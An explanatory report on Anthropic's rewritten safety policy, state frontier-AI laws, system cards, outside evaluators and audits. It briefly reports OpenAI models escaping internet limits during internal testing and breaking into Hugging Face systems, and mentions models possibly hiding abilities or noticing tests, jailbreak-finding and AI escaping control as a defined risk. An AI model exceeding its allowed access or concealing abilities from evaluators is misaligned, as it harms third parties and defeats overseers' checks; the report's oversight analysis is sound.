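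The policy is voluntary. Anthropic's executives and directors oversee it, and employees and the public can complain if the company violates it. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published a long defence of it the same day, arguing partly that the old rules had been distorting the company's safety work. Current employees rarely describe goal displacement at their own organisation in such detail, but Karnofsky was using it to justify his own revision. He is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so his family gains if the company does well.

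### Thresholds, safeguards and pauses

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version of the old design. It listed capabilities that would make a model much more dangerous and matched each one with safeguards. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at higher levels.

| Threshold | What the model could do | What Anthropic needed |
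|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 protection against misuse and against theft by most non-state attackers |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme | ASL-4 protection, still undefined |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that risks from models with harmful goals were acceptably low |
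| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, to stop theft by states |

To keep a model under ordinary safeguards, Anthropic's staff had to show that it was far enough below every threshold. They had to identify the most likely routes to disaster, test the model without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and try as hard as a realistic attacker would to get useful help from it. If they could not show that the model was below a threshold, Anthropic had to treat it as above.

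The company then had to write a Safeguards Report arguing that it met the stricter standard. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the argument was good enough. They shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults about the policy. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that were equally protective. If it couldn't do that, it had to withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also promised not to train an equally or more capable model until the required security was in place.

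A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones, provided Anthropic acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to regulate. The board could also amend the policy. Once a year, an outside firm would check whether Anthropic had followed the main procedures. This review covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that every report existed without judging whether any model was safe.

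### The cost of testing every three months

The clearest example of displacement predates the dispute. The first version of the policy required a full round of tests every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had forced teams to prioritise frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods. If a round takes about a month, which was the target in version 2.2, the change cuts testing from about four months a year to two.

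Anthropic's public log of the policy's versions (Anthropic, 2026) includes some admissions from that first year. The company finished one round of tests three days late, and says the delay improved the tests. Some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try a task several times and keeping the best answer. Without them, a model can look much less capable than it is. A model that solves a task on one attempt in five has an 89 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, but it lengthened the interval between rounds of tests, partly to avoid rushed work.

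This took time, and the people who did the testing noticed. The only evidence is the company's own description, which includes no figures for the hours involved or for how much the tests improved afterwards.

### Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. He began advising Anthropic on its own policy about a year after it started and joined the company full time in January 2025.

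Karnofsky's most general complaint is that compliance may take time away from what should be employees' top priorities. A policy like this creates a lot of work, and much of it falls on the employees who care most about safety. He doesn't estimate the hours lost or name a project that anyone abandoned, so this is a worry rather than a finding. The three-month tests come closest to an observed example.

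He also warns that people who find a requirement unreasonable may work hard to meet its letter and ignore its spirit. The resulting evidence would make the company look safer than it was. Karnofsky again gives no example, but the history of the ASL-3 security standard shows how this could happen. In May 2025, Anthropic made the standard easier to meet by narrowing it so that it no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. It put ASL-3 safeguards into effect the same month. Anthropic published the change and said that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that someone seeking a weapon was more likely to use a jailbreak, a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. That may well be right. Karnofsky says staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered such insiders, and thinks that stopping them would have been unrealistic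 in the time available.

Karnofsky bases his complaint about security partly on what he saw. The policy set off a company-wide effort to protect model weights, and much of that effort went into a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. Because weights are very large files, these limits slow a thief down and give security staff time to notice. Copying a terabyte takes about 17 minutes at a gigabyte a second but more than 11 days at a megabyte a second. Karnofsky considers the limits a reasonable bet, but he worries that the focus on weights led Anthropic to neglect many small, dull improvements that would protect it against other attacks.

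If so, Anthropic shifted effort to visible work, although the standard was about whether attackers could steal the weights. He observed that effort was concentrated, but only suspects that ordinary security was neglected. In version 2.2, Anthropic also called for routine measures such as software patching, access controls and monitoring, and expected 5 to 10 per cent of employees to work on security. If Anthropic neglected ordinary security, it was partly because of how it chose to pursue the standard, and not only because of what the standard required.

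Karnofsky's most direct testimony is about pressure on judgement. Staff generally understood CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 to require protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky believes Anthropic could not have achieved that within about two years without pausing AI development or slowing it almost as severely. He describes enormous pressure, which he also felt, to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions. The Nimrod team had a similar incentive when it rated its outstanding hazards.

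Pressure matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it was by the time of the rewrite. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but admitted that ruling out the threshold required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

The old policy also deliberately allowed a mild form of wrongful failure. Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove them dangerous either. In announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Even an extensive laboratory trial left the question open, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful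 models are available by the end. If the models were harmless, Anthropic paid for safeguards it didn't need, which is reasonable when the other possible mistake is helping somebody make a biological weapon. The decision also shows that the company could reach an inconvenient verdict, at least when it could bear the consequences.

Karnofsky was central to this work, so his account is good evidence of how the rules affected the people applying them. It cannot show that Anthropic's models would have been safer without the policy. Nobody has measured the work the policy displaced or compared Anthropic with a similar company without such rules.

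### What the policy achieved

Karnofsky also credits the old policy with real improvements, and his view carries extra weight because he was replacing that policy. His main example is the development of classifiers, automated filters that check users' requests and the model's answers for content that could help with chemical or biological weapons, and block it. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks on these subjects without a very similar policy.

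Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy. Engineers had to build them into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption. Companies that offered Claude on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. Many of these people had other priorities, and a public goal with the leadership's support gave them a reason to cooperate. Karnofsky is not sure the result was worth the effort. According to Anthropic, some other AI companies have since introduced similar classifiers.

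The Safeguards Report of May 2025 was made for inspection, to explain to Anthropic's board and the public why the company believed it met the ASL-3 standard, but it also proved useful internally. Karnofsky, who worked on it, found that gathering information from across the company showed where its biggest weaknesses were and which safeguards its argument depended on most. Afterwards, when someone proposed weakening a filter or exempting a customer, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. The consultants who wrote about the Nimrod had no such influence over how crews flew it.

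Yet for almost a year after Anthropic introduced the safeguards, the filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes this serious gap, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and which the company disclosed in August 2026. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even relatively unsophisticated people seeking weapons.

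Anthropic later had a Claude model search everything the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. The remaining 62 amount to fewer than one in two million exchanges, though one serious conversation could do harm and an AI reviewer can miss things.

On paper, the old policy already required anyone using a model with weaker safeguards to have other controls that provided equivalent assurance. There is no sign that writing reports caused the lapse, so it is not a case of displacement. But like the missing fire extinguishers in the Nimrod's dry bay, the gap would have been easier to find by checking the system than by improving the argument. An employee who sent a forbidden test request through each platform would probably have found it in an afternoon.

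### Roadmaps and risk reports

The new policy separates what Anthropic promises to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises on its own to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves is now a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic's reason is that if one company pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

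Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version in early December. It requires two main kinds of document:

- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic reports whether it has met them, but they are not binding.
- A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from the company's models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. A system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model, describes that model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

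Karnofsky had seen that ASL-4 was too daunting and vague for staff to plan for, and he designed the roadmap to avoid that problem. Under ASL-4, staff could either gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope the threshold was far away. He thinks goals motivate people best when they are ambitious but achievable. He also expects risk reports to be more honest than the old assessments, because admitting to a high risk no longer means the company must stop.

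The policy requires an outside expert to review a risk report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewer. The reviewer's organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewer sees almost everything and publishes an opinion. In February Anthropic said that its models did not yet require such a review but it was already running pilots.

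Anthropic still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else with a highly capable model. In that case, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to match its competitors' safety if every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Both promises depend on facts about other companies that Anthropic often will not know.

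### What has happened under the new policy

Some roadmap goals have been more informative than others. One was to launch ambitious research projects on security. Anthropic launched them within about six weeks, which met the goal but showed only that work had begun, and then set more detailed goals for the projects. Another was to become at least as good at finding jailbreaks for its biological and chemical weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Meeting this goal comes much closer to demonstrating a result, because the outsiders' discoveries provide a benchmark, although Anthropic made the comparison itself.

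The August risk report disclosed the missing filters and an unreleased internal model. It also raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model acts on harmful goals, from "very low" to "low". These unwelcome findings are consistent with Karnofsky's prediction about honesty, but they don't test it well. Nobody knows what Anthropic would have written under the old rules, and a rating of "low" is still far from one that would embarrass the company into stopping.

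Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment of misalignment on eight main claims, each with supporting arguments, so it resembles a safety case. One section explains how the assessment could be wrong. For example, models may hide their abilities better, or notice that they are being tested more often, than the company thinks. The report also includes a review by Claude, which can spot weak reasoning but is hardly independent, since Anthropic trained it and the report is about the safety of Anthropic's models.

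Anthropic has found it hard to define the threshold for automated AI research, which determines when a model counts as "highly capable". One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, they together produce ninefold growth. Doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth, or two normal years of progress in one. Version 3.4 clarifies that the pace must actually rise. If growth would have slowed to threefold without AI's help and AI kept it at ninefold, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even though AI had doubled the pace relative to what it would have been.

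The argument is that a steady trend gives little reason to expect a runaway acceleration. This is plausible, but Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July. Even if assessors report honestly on whether a model has crossed a threshold, pressure can still affect where the company sets it. Outsiders can at least see the revisions in the published change log.

In November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Techkoll article adds that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

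### The dispute over the promise to pause

Critics think Anthropic dropped its promise just as it was about to constrain the company. Karnofsky himself says the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. His account of the pressure on assessors, even if entirely true, can also support the opposite conclusion. Any rule that could stop a company from training its next model will make people hope it doesn't apply, so on this view Anthropic should have kept the rule and let someone with no stake in the answer decide when it applied.

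Many people in the AI safety community had believed that the promise was binding. One critic recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was a commitment the company could not later back out of. Others said that people had chosen jobs because of it. They had expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the link between dangerous capabilities and a pause. They argued that a company has not made a commitment if it can rewrite it whenever its leaders dislike the result. Some also objected that if no company has to show that its models are safe, not showing it will become normal.

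Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but he says a voluntary pause was never a main aim of such policies. The proposal he worked on with METR in 2023 suggested that developers could continue if others were racing ahead, as long as they said openly that continuing was no longer safe. He had hoped the policies would lead to regulation. He also rejects the idea that Anthropic can change its policy at will, noting that he began pushing for this revision in February 2025 and it took a year.

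The old policy gives some support to both sides. Version 2.2 opens by describing "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The exception for reckless competitors is in a footnote on page 13. A careful reader would have known about it, but most people who heard of the promise probably didn't.

Karnofsky gives two reasons against keeping the promise and using the exception when the time came. He expects using it would have alarmed nobody, and would have taught other developers that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He also thinks a company that paused alone would look alarmist, because for a long time it will be unable to prove either that its models are safe or that they are dangerous. Some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity. He does not rule out a pause, and Anthropic has since clarified that it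 can still pause whenever it sees fit. His critics reply that a company with such fears should campaign loudly for a pause that applies to everyone.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also point out that the old exception would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little to the danger. The temptation remains under the new policy, because Anthropic may still justify going ahead by comparing itself with its competitors. If that comparison plays a major role, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

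They object that the new policy, by dropping the promise, makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may weaken their own policies without publishing anything like a risk report in return. They also argue that Anthropic could have made more binding promises without giving up much, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to its roadmap goals or requiring board approval before it releases especially capable models. They write that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework" because it sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

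The school ratings in Madhya Pradesh were frank, but teaching did not change. An honest risk report could likewise tell readers that a model is dangerous without stopping the company from releasing it. If independent reviewers made the findings, Anthropic could attach consequences to them without relying on the judgment of people who would suffer those consequences. Karnofsky wants regular outside reviews as soon as possible but defends not requiring them yet, because few organisations have the expertise, and many of those include friends of Anthropic's staff or might hope for donations from them. The company would also struggle to answer an unfair review in public, because the details are confidential.

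Williams and Freund argue that if the real obstacle is that no company can safely pause alone, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation. In November 2026 its chief executive proposed principles for AI legislation. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developer will withhold it at signs of trouble, either by choice or because the law requires it. A law requiring every developer to do this would remove the main reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise, but someone would still have to decide when a model looked dangerous enough to withhold.

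## Reporting laws and outside audits for frontier AI developers

Anthropic adopted its safety policy voluntarily and could rewrite it. Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to publish such a policy, and the state can fine a company that violates its own policy. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. The European Union began enforcing its rules in August 2026, and six American companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Much of the evidence these overseers want must come from the people who test the models and design their safeguards, so producing it could take time away from safety work.

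### What developers must show

The three state laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and they impose the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human supervision, or by escaping its developer's control.

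The table compares the duties of large developers. It draws on the text of the California law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and on two summaries by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| Duty | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it and review it every year | The same | The same, from 2028 | Made for inspection |
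| Report on a new model | Publish it by the day of release | The same | The same | By-product test results, with a write-up made for inspection |
| Risk from models used inside the company | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Summary every three months | Summary every three months, or on an agreed schedule | Made for inspection |
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours | By-product logs, with a report made for inspection |
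| Outside checks | Disclose how far outside evaluators were involved | The same | The same, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Mostly made for inspection |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year | Made for inspection |

The framework and the release report are public. The summaries and incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, and the Illinois emergency management agency. In all three states, a developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

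Developers would produce some of the required information even without these laws. They already test their models and keep logs, and a company whose model had escaped its control would presumably investigate even if no law required it. A system card counts as the release report in all three states, so a company that already publishes one may need to add only a few facts, such as the languages the model supports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as substantially harmonised, so one framework can largely serve for all of them.

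The EU covers more models because its threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American one. Its AI Act sets broad duties, and a code of practice explains how developers can meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code. Meta declined, so it must show its compliance with the act another way. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists the code's deadlines for reporting incidents: two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Developers then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. Signatories must also bring in outside evaluators for a new model, unless it is similar to one already considered safe enough or they can't find qualified evaluators.

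In the United States, the White House has relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with four commitments and no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the dates they agreed in December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet the auditor requirement by signing a contract before any audit is done.

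The American threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations may leave out many capable models. In CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, Laura Caroli cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models, made by xAI and OpenAI, exceed the threshold. About fifteen others fall between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. But Kodama and Chen list Google and Anthropic among the companies governed by the Californian and European rules. Developers seldom publish how much computing power they used, so outsiders can't easily tell which models the state laws cover.

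### Deadlines tied to a model's release

All three state laws require a report by the day a developer releases a new model. This timing is convenient because companies already run tests and publish system cards at release. One AI safety researcher argues that it is a bad time to add more work because companies are usually in a great hurry to release, and anything that could delay a release will get done on time regardless of quality. The company would pull safety researchers off slower work to finish the report, and the rush would lead those researchers to use their time badly.

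The researcher also objects that most of the danger probably begins before release. By the time a model is released, the company has often been using it internally for some time, and thieves could already have stolen it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how, in 2026, OpenAI's models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule about releases may also lead staff to think of unreleased models as safe.

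Suppose a company starts using a model internally on 1 February and releases it on 1 July. A report due at release would come after five months of internal use, or not at all if the company never released the model. A quarterly report at the end of March would come after two months in either case.

The researcher therefore prefers reports every quarter, or within a month or so of a release. Companies would also have to disclose any model much more capable than anything they had released, once they had used it internally for a certain time. They could delay the details by a few months to avoid revealing their plans.

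With quarterly reports, a model that enters use on 1 April might not appear in a report until the end of June, so for three months the only evidence of its safety would be a report on an earlier model. That delay is tolerable if progress is steady and safeguards have some margin. The researcher suggests that safeguards should be strong enough for any model the company might plausibly train in the next six months. If AI began to speed up its own development, a six-month margin might not be possible, and the reports would have to come more often. A report before internal use begins would close the gap but make the rush worse, and companies would resist revealing models they had not announced.

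The argument is a prediction based on incentives, made with the caveat that tying duties to releases may still be right if no other arrangement is practical. Anthropic's rushed early rounds of safety tests support the worry about deadlines, but they were on a three-month schedule. A quarterly deadline avoids launch pressure but can still come too soon if staff have to run new tests for each report.

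The state laws already combine the two approaches by requiring both the release report and regular summaries of risk from internal use. California's law requires a summary of "any assessment" of that risk. Read literally, this lets a developer report less by assessing the risk less often, unless its own framework commits it to more. The wording spares staff from running tests just to fill in a form, but it weakens the check on the models that the researcher worries about most.

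### What system cards include and leave out

The release report is useful only if outsiders can judge the tests in it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a checklist called STREAM. The three cards date from the spring and early summer of 2025 and were among the most detailed then available. STREAM lists what a reader needs to know about a test of chemical or biological knowledge, such as the number of questions, how the company got the model to do its best, and how human experts performed.

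Of the 23 items on the list that Reed and colleagues summarised, 16 were met in part by at least one card, and eight were met in full by at least one. No single test met as many. The best-documented test in the o3 card met 11 of 20 applicable items at least partly, while those in the Opus and Gemini cards met 11 of 23 and 5 of 19.

Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. The Gemini card compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the others, though the experts had answered a harder version of one test. Readers of the original card would have learned that the new model was somewhat better than the old one, but not that it could match specialists.

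In the o3 system card, the format of a test on troubleshooting virology experiments hid an improvement in a dangerous skill. OpenAI asked for one correct answer to each question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran a harder version in which the model had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent to o1's 35. SecureBio had not yet published its advice on the format, so OpenAI was not ignoring it.

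The Opus card reported results from a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example question, so a reader couldn't tell whether the test required planning or just looking up facts. None of the three cards fully described how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities. Nor did any state concretely what result would have proved its conclusions wrong, a weakness the Nimrod safety case shared.

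Some of these gaps would take much longer to fix than others. Copying the number of questions from a test's original paper or printing one harmless example takes minutes, while recruiting virologists to sit the test might take weeks. A regulator who wanted better reports for little effort could start with the quick fixes.

The new laws don't require either. Large developers must publish "summaries" of their risk assessments and the results, and California's law encourages but doesn't require them to match the industry's best practice. All three of the 2025 cards might have met these requirements. Reed and colleagues chose only three cards, from companies that disclosed more than most. Judging whether a card met an item was also partly subjective, although they invited the companies to object. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* similarly criticizes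 biological tests in general because their methods and results are often opaque. Companies may be withholding details that could help someone make a weapon, but Epoch AI doubts that this fully explains the opacity.

### Testers who get days instead of weeks

Companies also ask outsiders to test models before release. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers now get far less time, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several may share one connection to the model and reach its usage limit before they can test thoroughly. Kodama and Chen note that the European code recommends at least twenty business days for testing.

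Good tests have also become expensive. The company EquiStamp considered building a harder cybersecurity test in which models would have to find serious, unpublished software flaws. Its founder said that to do this responsibly, he would have to buy details of such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, says testers get short windows and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. This dependence gives testers a reason to go easy on the companies.

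These are a few people's accounts, and Axios doesn't count how often testing time has shrunk. They fit the prediction that safety work tied to a release gets rushed, but they also fit the simpler explanation that companies are releasing models more often and would give testers little time whatever the law said. If a state required outside tests before each release without setting a minimum length, it might only add another rushed step to the launch. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, while questions remain about the science and the evaluators' independence.

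### What companies do with the findings

An outside test makes a model safer only if somebody acts on the result. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, which the Belfer Center published in November 2026, looks for signs that this happens. It covers 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contain 1,120 distinct findings.

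The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks. Of those, 179 met their criteria for a significant risk. They then searched for company responses, counting only those that were public, specific and proportionate to the problem. The company had to have documented a particular remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding.

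The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 per cent. They found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had influenced government policy in some documented way, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The lack of a public response to 154 findings does not prove that companies ignored them. A company may fix a flaw without announcing it, particularly if an announcement would tell attackers where to look. It may fix the problem in its next model without crediting the outsider who found it, or it may already have known. If companies had acted privately on half of the 154, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57 per cent. The public record would look the same if they had acted on only 25. The researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence of a consistent response.

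If a company doesn't report what it did about a finding, an overseer cannot rely on the repair, even if the company made one, because nobody can confirm it. The next tester may also spend some of the few days before release rediscovering a problem that the company fixed last year. In food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, established bodies oversee companies under formal arrangements. The Belfer Center researchers want similar arrangements for AI, with rules on access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. Asking a company to file one sentence on what it did about each significant finding would require very little writing and would make it much harder for the company to do nothing.

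Most of the findings date from before any of the state laws took effect, so the count covers voluntary arrangements. Repeating the count in two years would show whether the laws had changed anything.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is an older law of this kind. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain software to screen candidates to have an independent auditor check it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the software. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators looked for these documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

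They couldn't work out how many of the others were breaking the law, because it covers only software that substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit on its website may have no such software, may have decided that the law doesn't apply because a manager has the final say, or may be hoping that nobody checks.

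Few people checked. In December 2025, the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law. The city's consumer and worker protection department had looked at 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

This is mostly avoidance, which calls for a different remedy from displacement. An employer that publishes nothing has not taken time from fair hiring to prove that its hiring is fair. It would be displacement if an employer paid for the audit, tuned its software to pass, and stopped looking for kinds of unfairness that the audit leaves out. Shorter audits might persuade a few more employers to comply, but clearer rules about who has to comply, and someone to enforce them, would probably persuade more.

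Frontier developers will find it harder to escape notice because there are few of them, their revenue is on record, and New York and Illinois make them register. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general set up a dedicated team in November, before the law took effect. But developers keep some of the same discretion. Under the Californian law, each developer's framework describes how it decides whether it has modified a model "substantially" enough to need a new report. A company in a hurry could avoid a new report by deciding that its latest improvement was small.

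### Auditors with a desk in the building

Illinois will go further than the other states by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a broader shift from documents that companies write about themselves to independent verification. According to Caroli, California and New York had both considered requiring outside checks but dropped the idea.

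The audit is annual, so it avoids the rush before a launch. Its main limitation is that it assesses whether the developer has followed its own framework. The auditor must report any material deviation and describe the company's internal controls, but a developer with an undemanding framework could pass every year. Developers can also be fined for breaking their frameworks, which gives their lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. Anthropic's outside review under its old policy similarly covered only procedure.

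Evaluators could learn more by working inside the company. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee, usually in the company's offices. METR carried out the first such assessment at a frontier developer in March 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators permanently inside frontier companies, with access comparable to that of Anthropic's risk teams and the right to publish their findings.

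An embedded evaluator can rely largely on by-product evidence, such as the messages staff sent while deciding whether a test result was worrying, which nobody wrote to impress an auditor. Olken's auditors in Java had a similar advantage when they inspected the road as well as the accounts. Embedded evaluation also takes up the company's staff time, because documents alone are not enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. He also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and such people are scarce.

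Chiodo is still wary of Amodei's proposal, because auditors who have a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also worry about redaction. Amodei says that Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards expects arguments over what to redact to be political and commercial.

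Moving evaluators between companies every year or so would limit friendships with staff, though each new team would have to learn how the company works. A public count of the passages a company removed, grouped by permitted reason, would help readers judge the redactions. California already requires developers to describe and justify redactions in their published documents and to keep the full text for five years.

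### The case for compulsory reports

Supporters of the laws can reply that reports cost little compared with the resources of the companies that write them. Suppose a developer employs 20 people full time on reports and audits, at $1 million each a year. The total of $20 million would be 4 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the full rules cover, and 0.2 per cent for a company with revenue of $10 billion.

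Money is the wrong measure if the people are hard to replace. If those 20 came from a group of 100 safety researchers, the company would have lost a fifth of its safety research to save a trivial sum. It could avoid most of that loss by hiring writers and project managers, and by asking researchers only for what nobody else can supply. Karnofsky had the same worry about Anthropic's old policy, but gave no figures. A company could find out how much research time it is losing by having its safety staff log their compliance work for a few months.

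Reports also give governments evidence they lack. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, argues that legislators who act early may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave the public exposed. The Californian law is meant to ease this problem by letting companies design their own precautions, making them disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies the means to check it. The report treats the law as a first step that the state will need to strengthen. Some of the many people who wrote or advised on the report have since gone to work for Anthropic, OpenAI or the Californian office that receives the incident reports.

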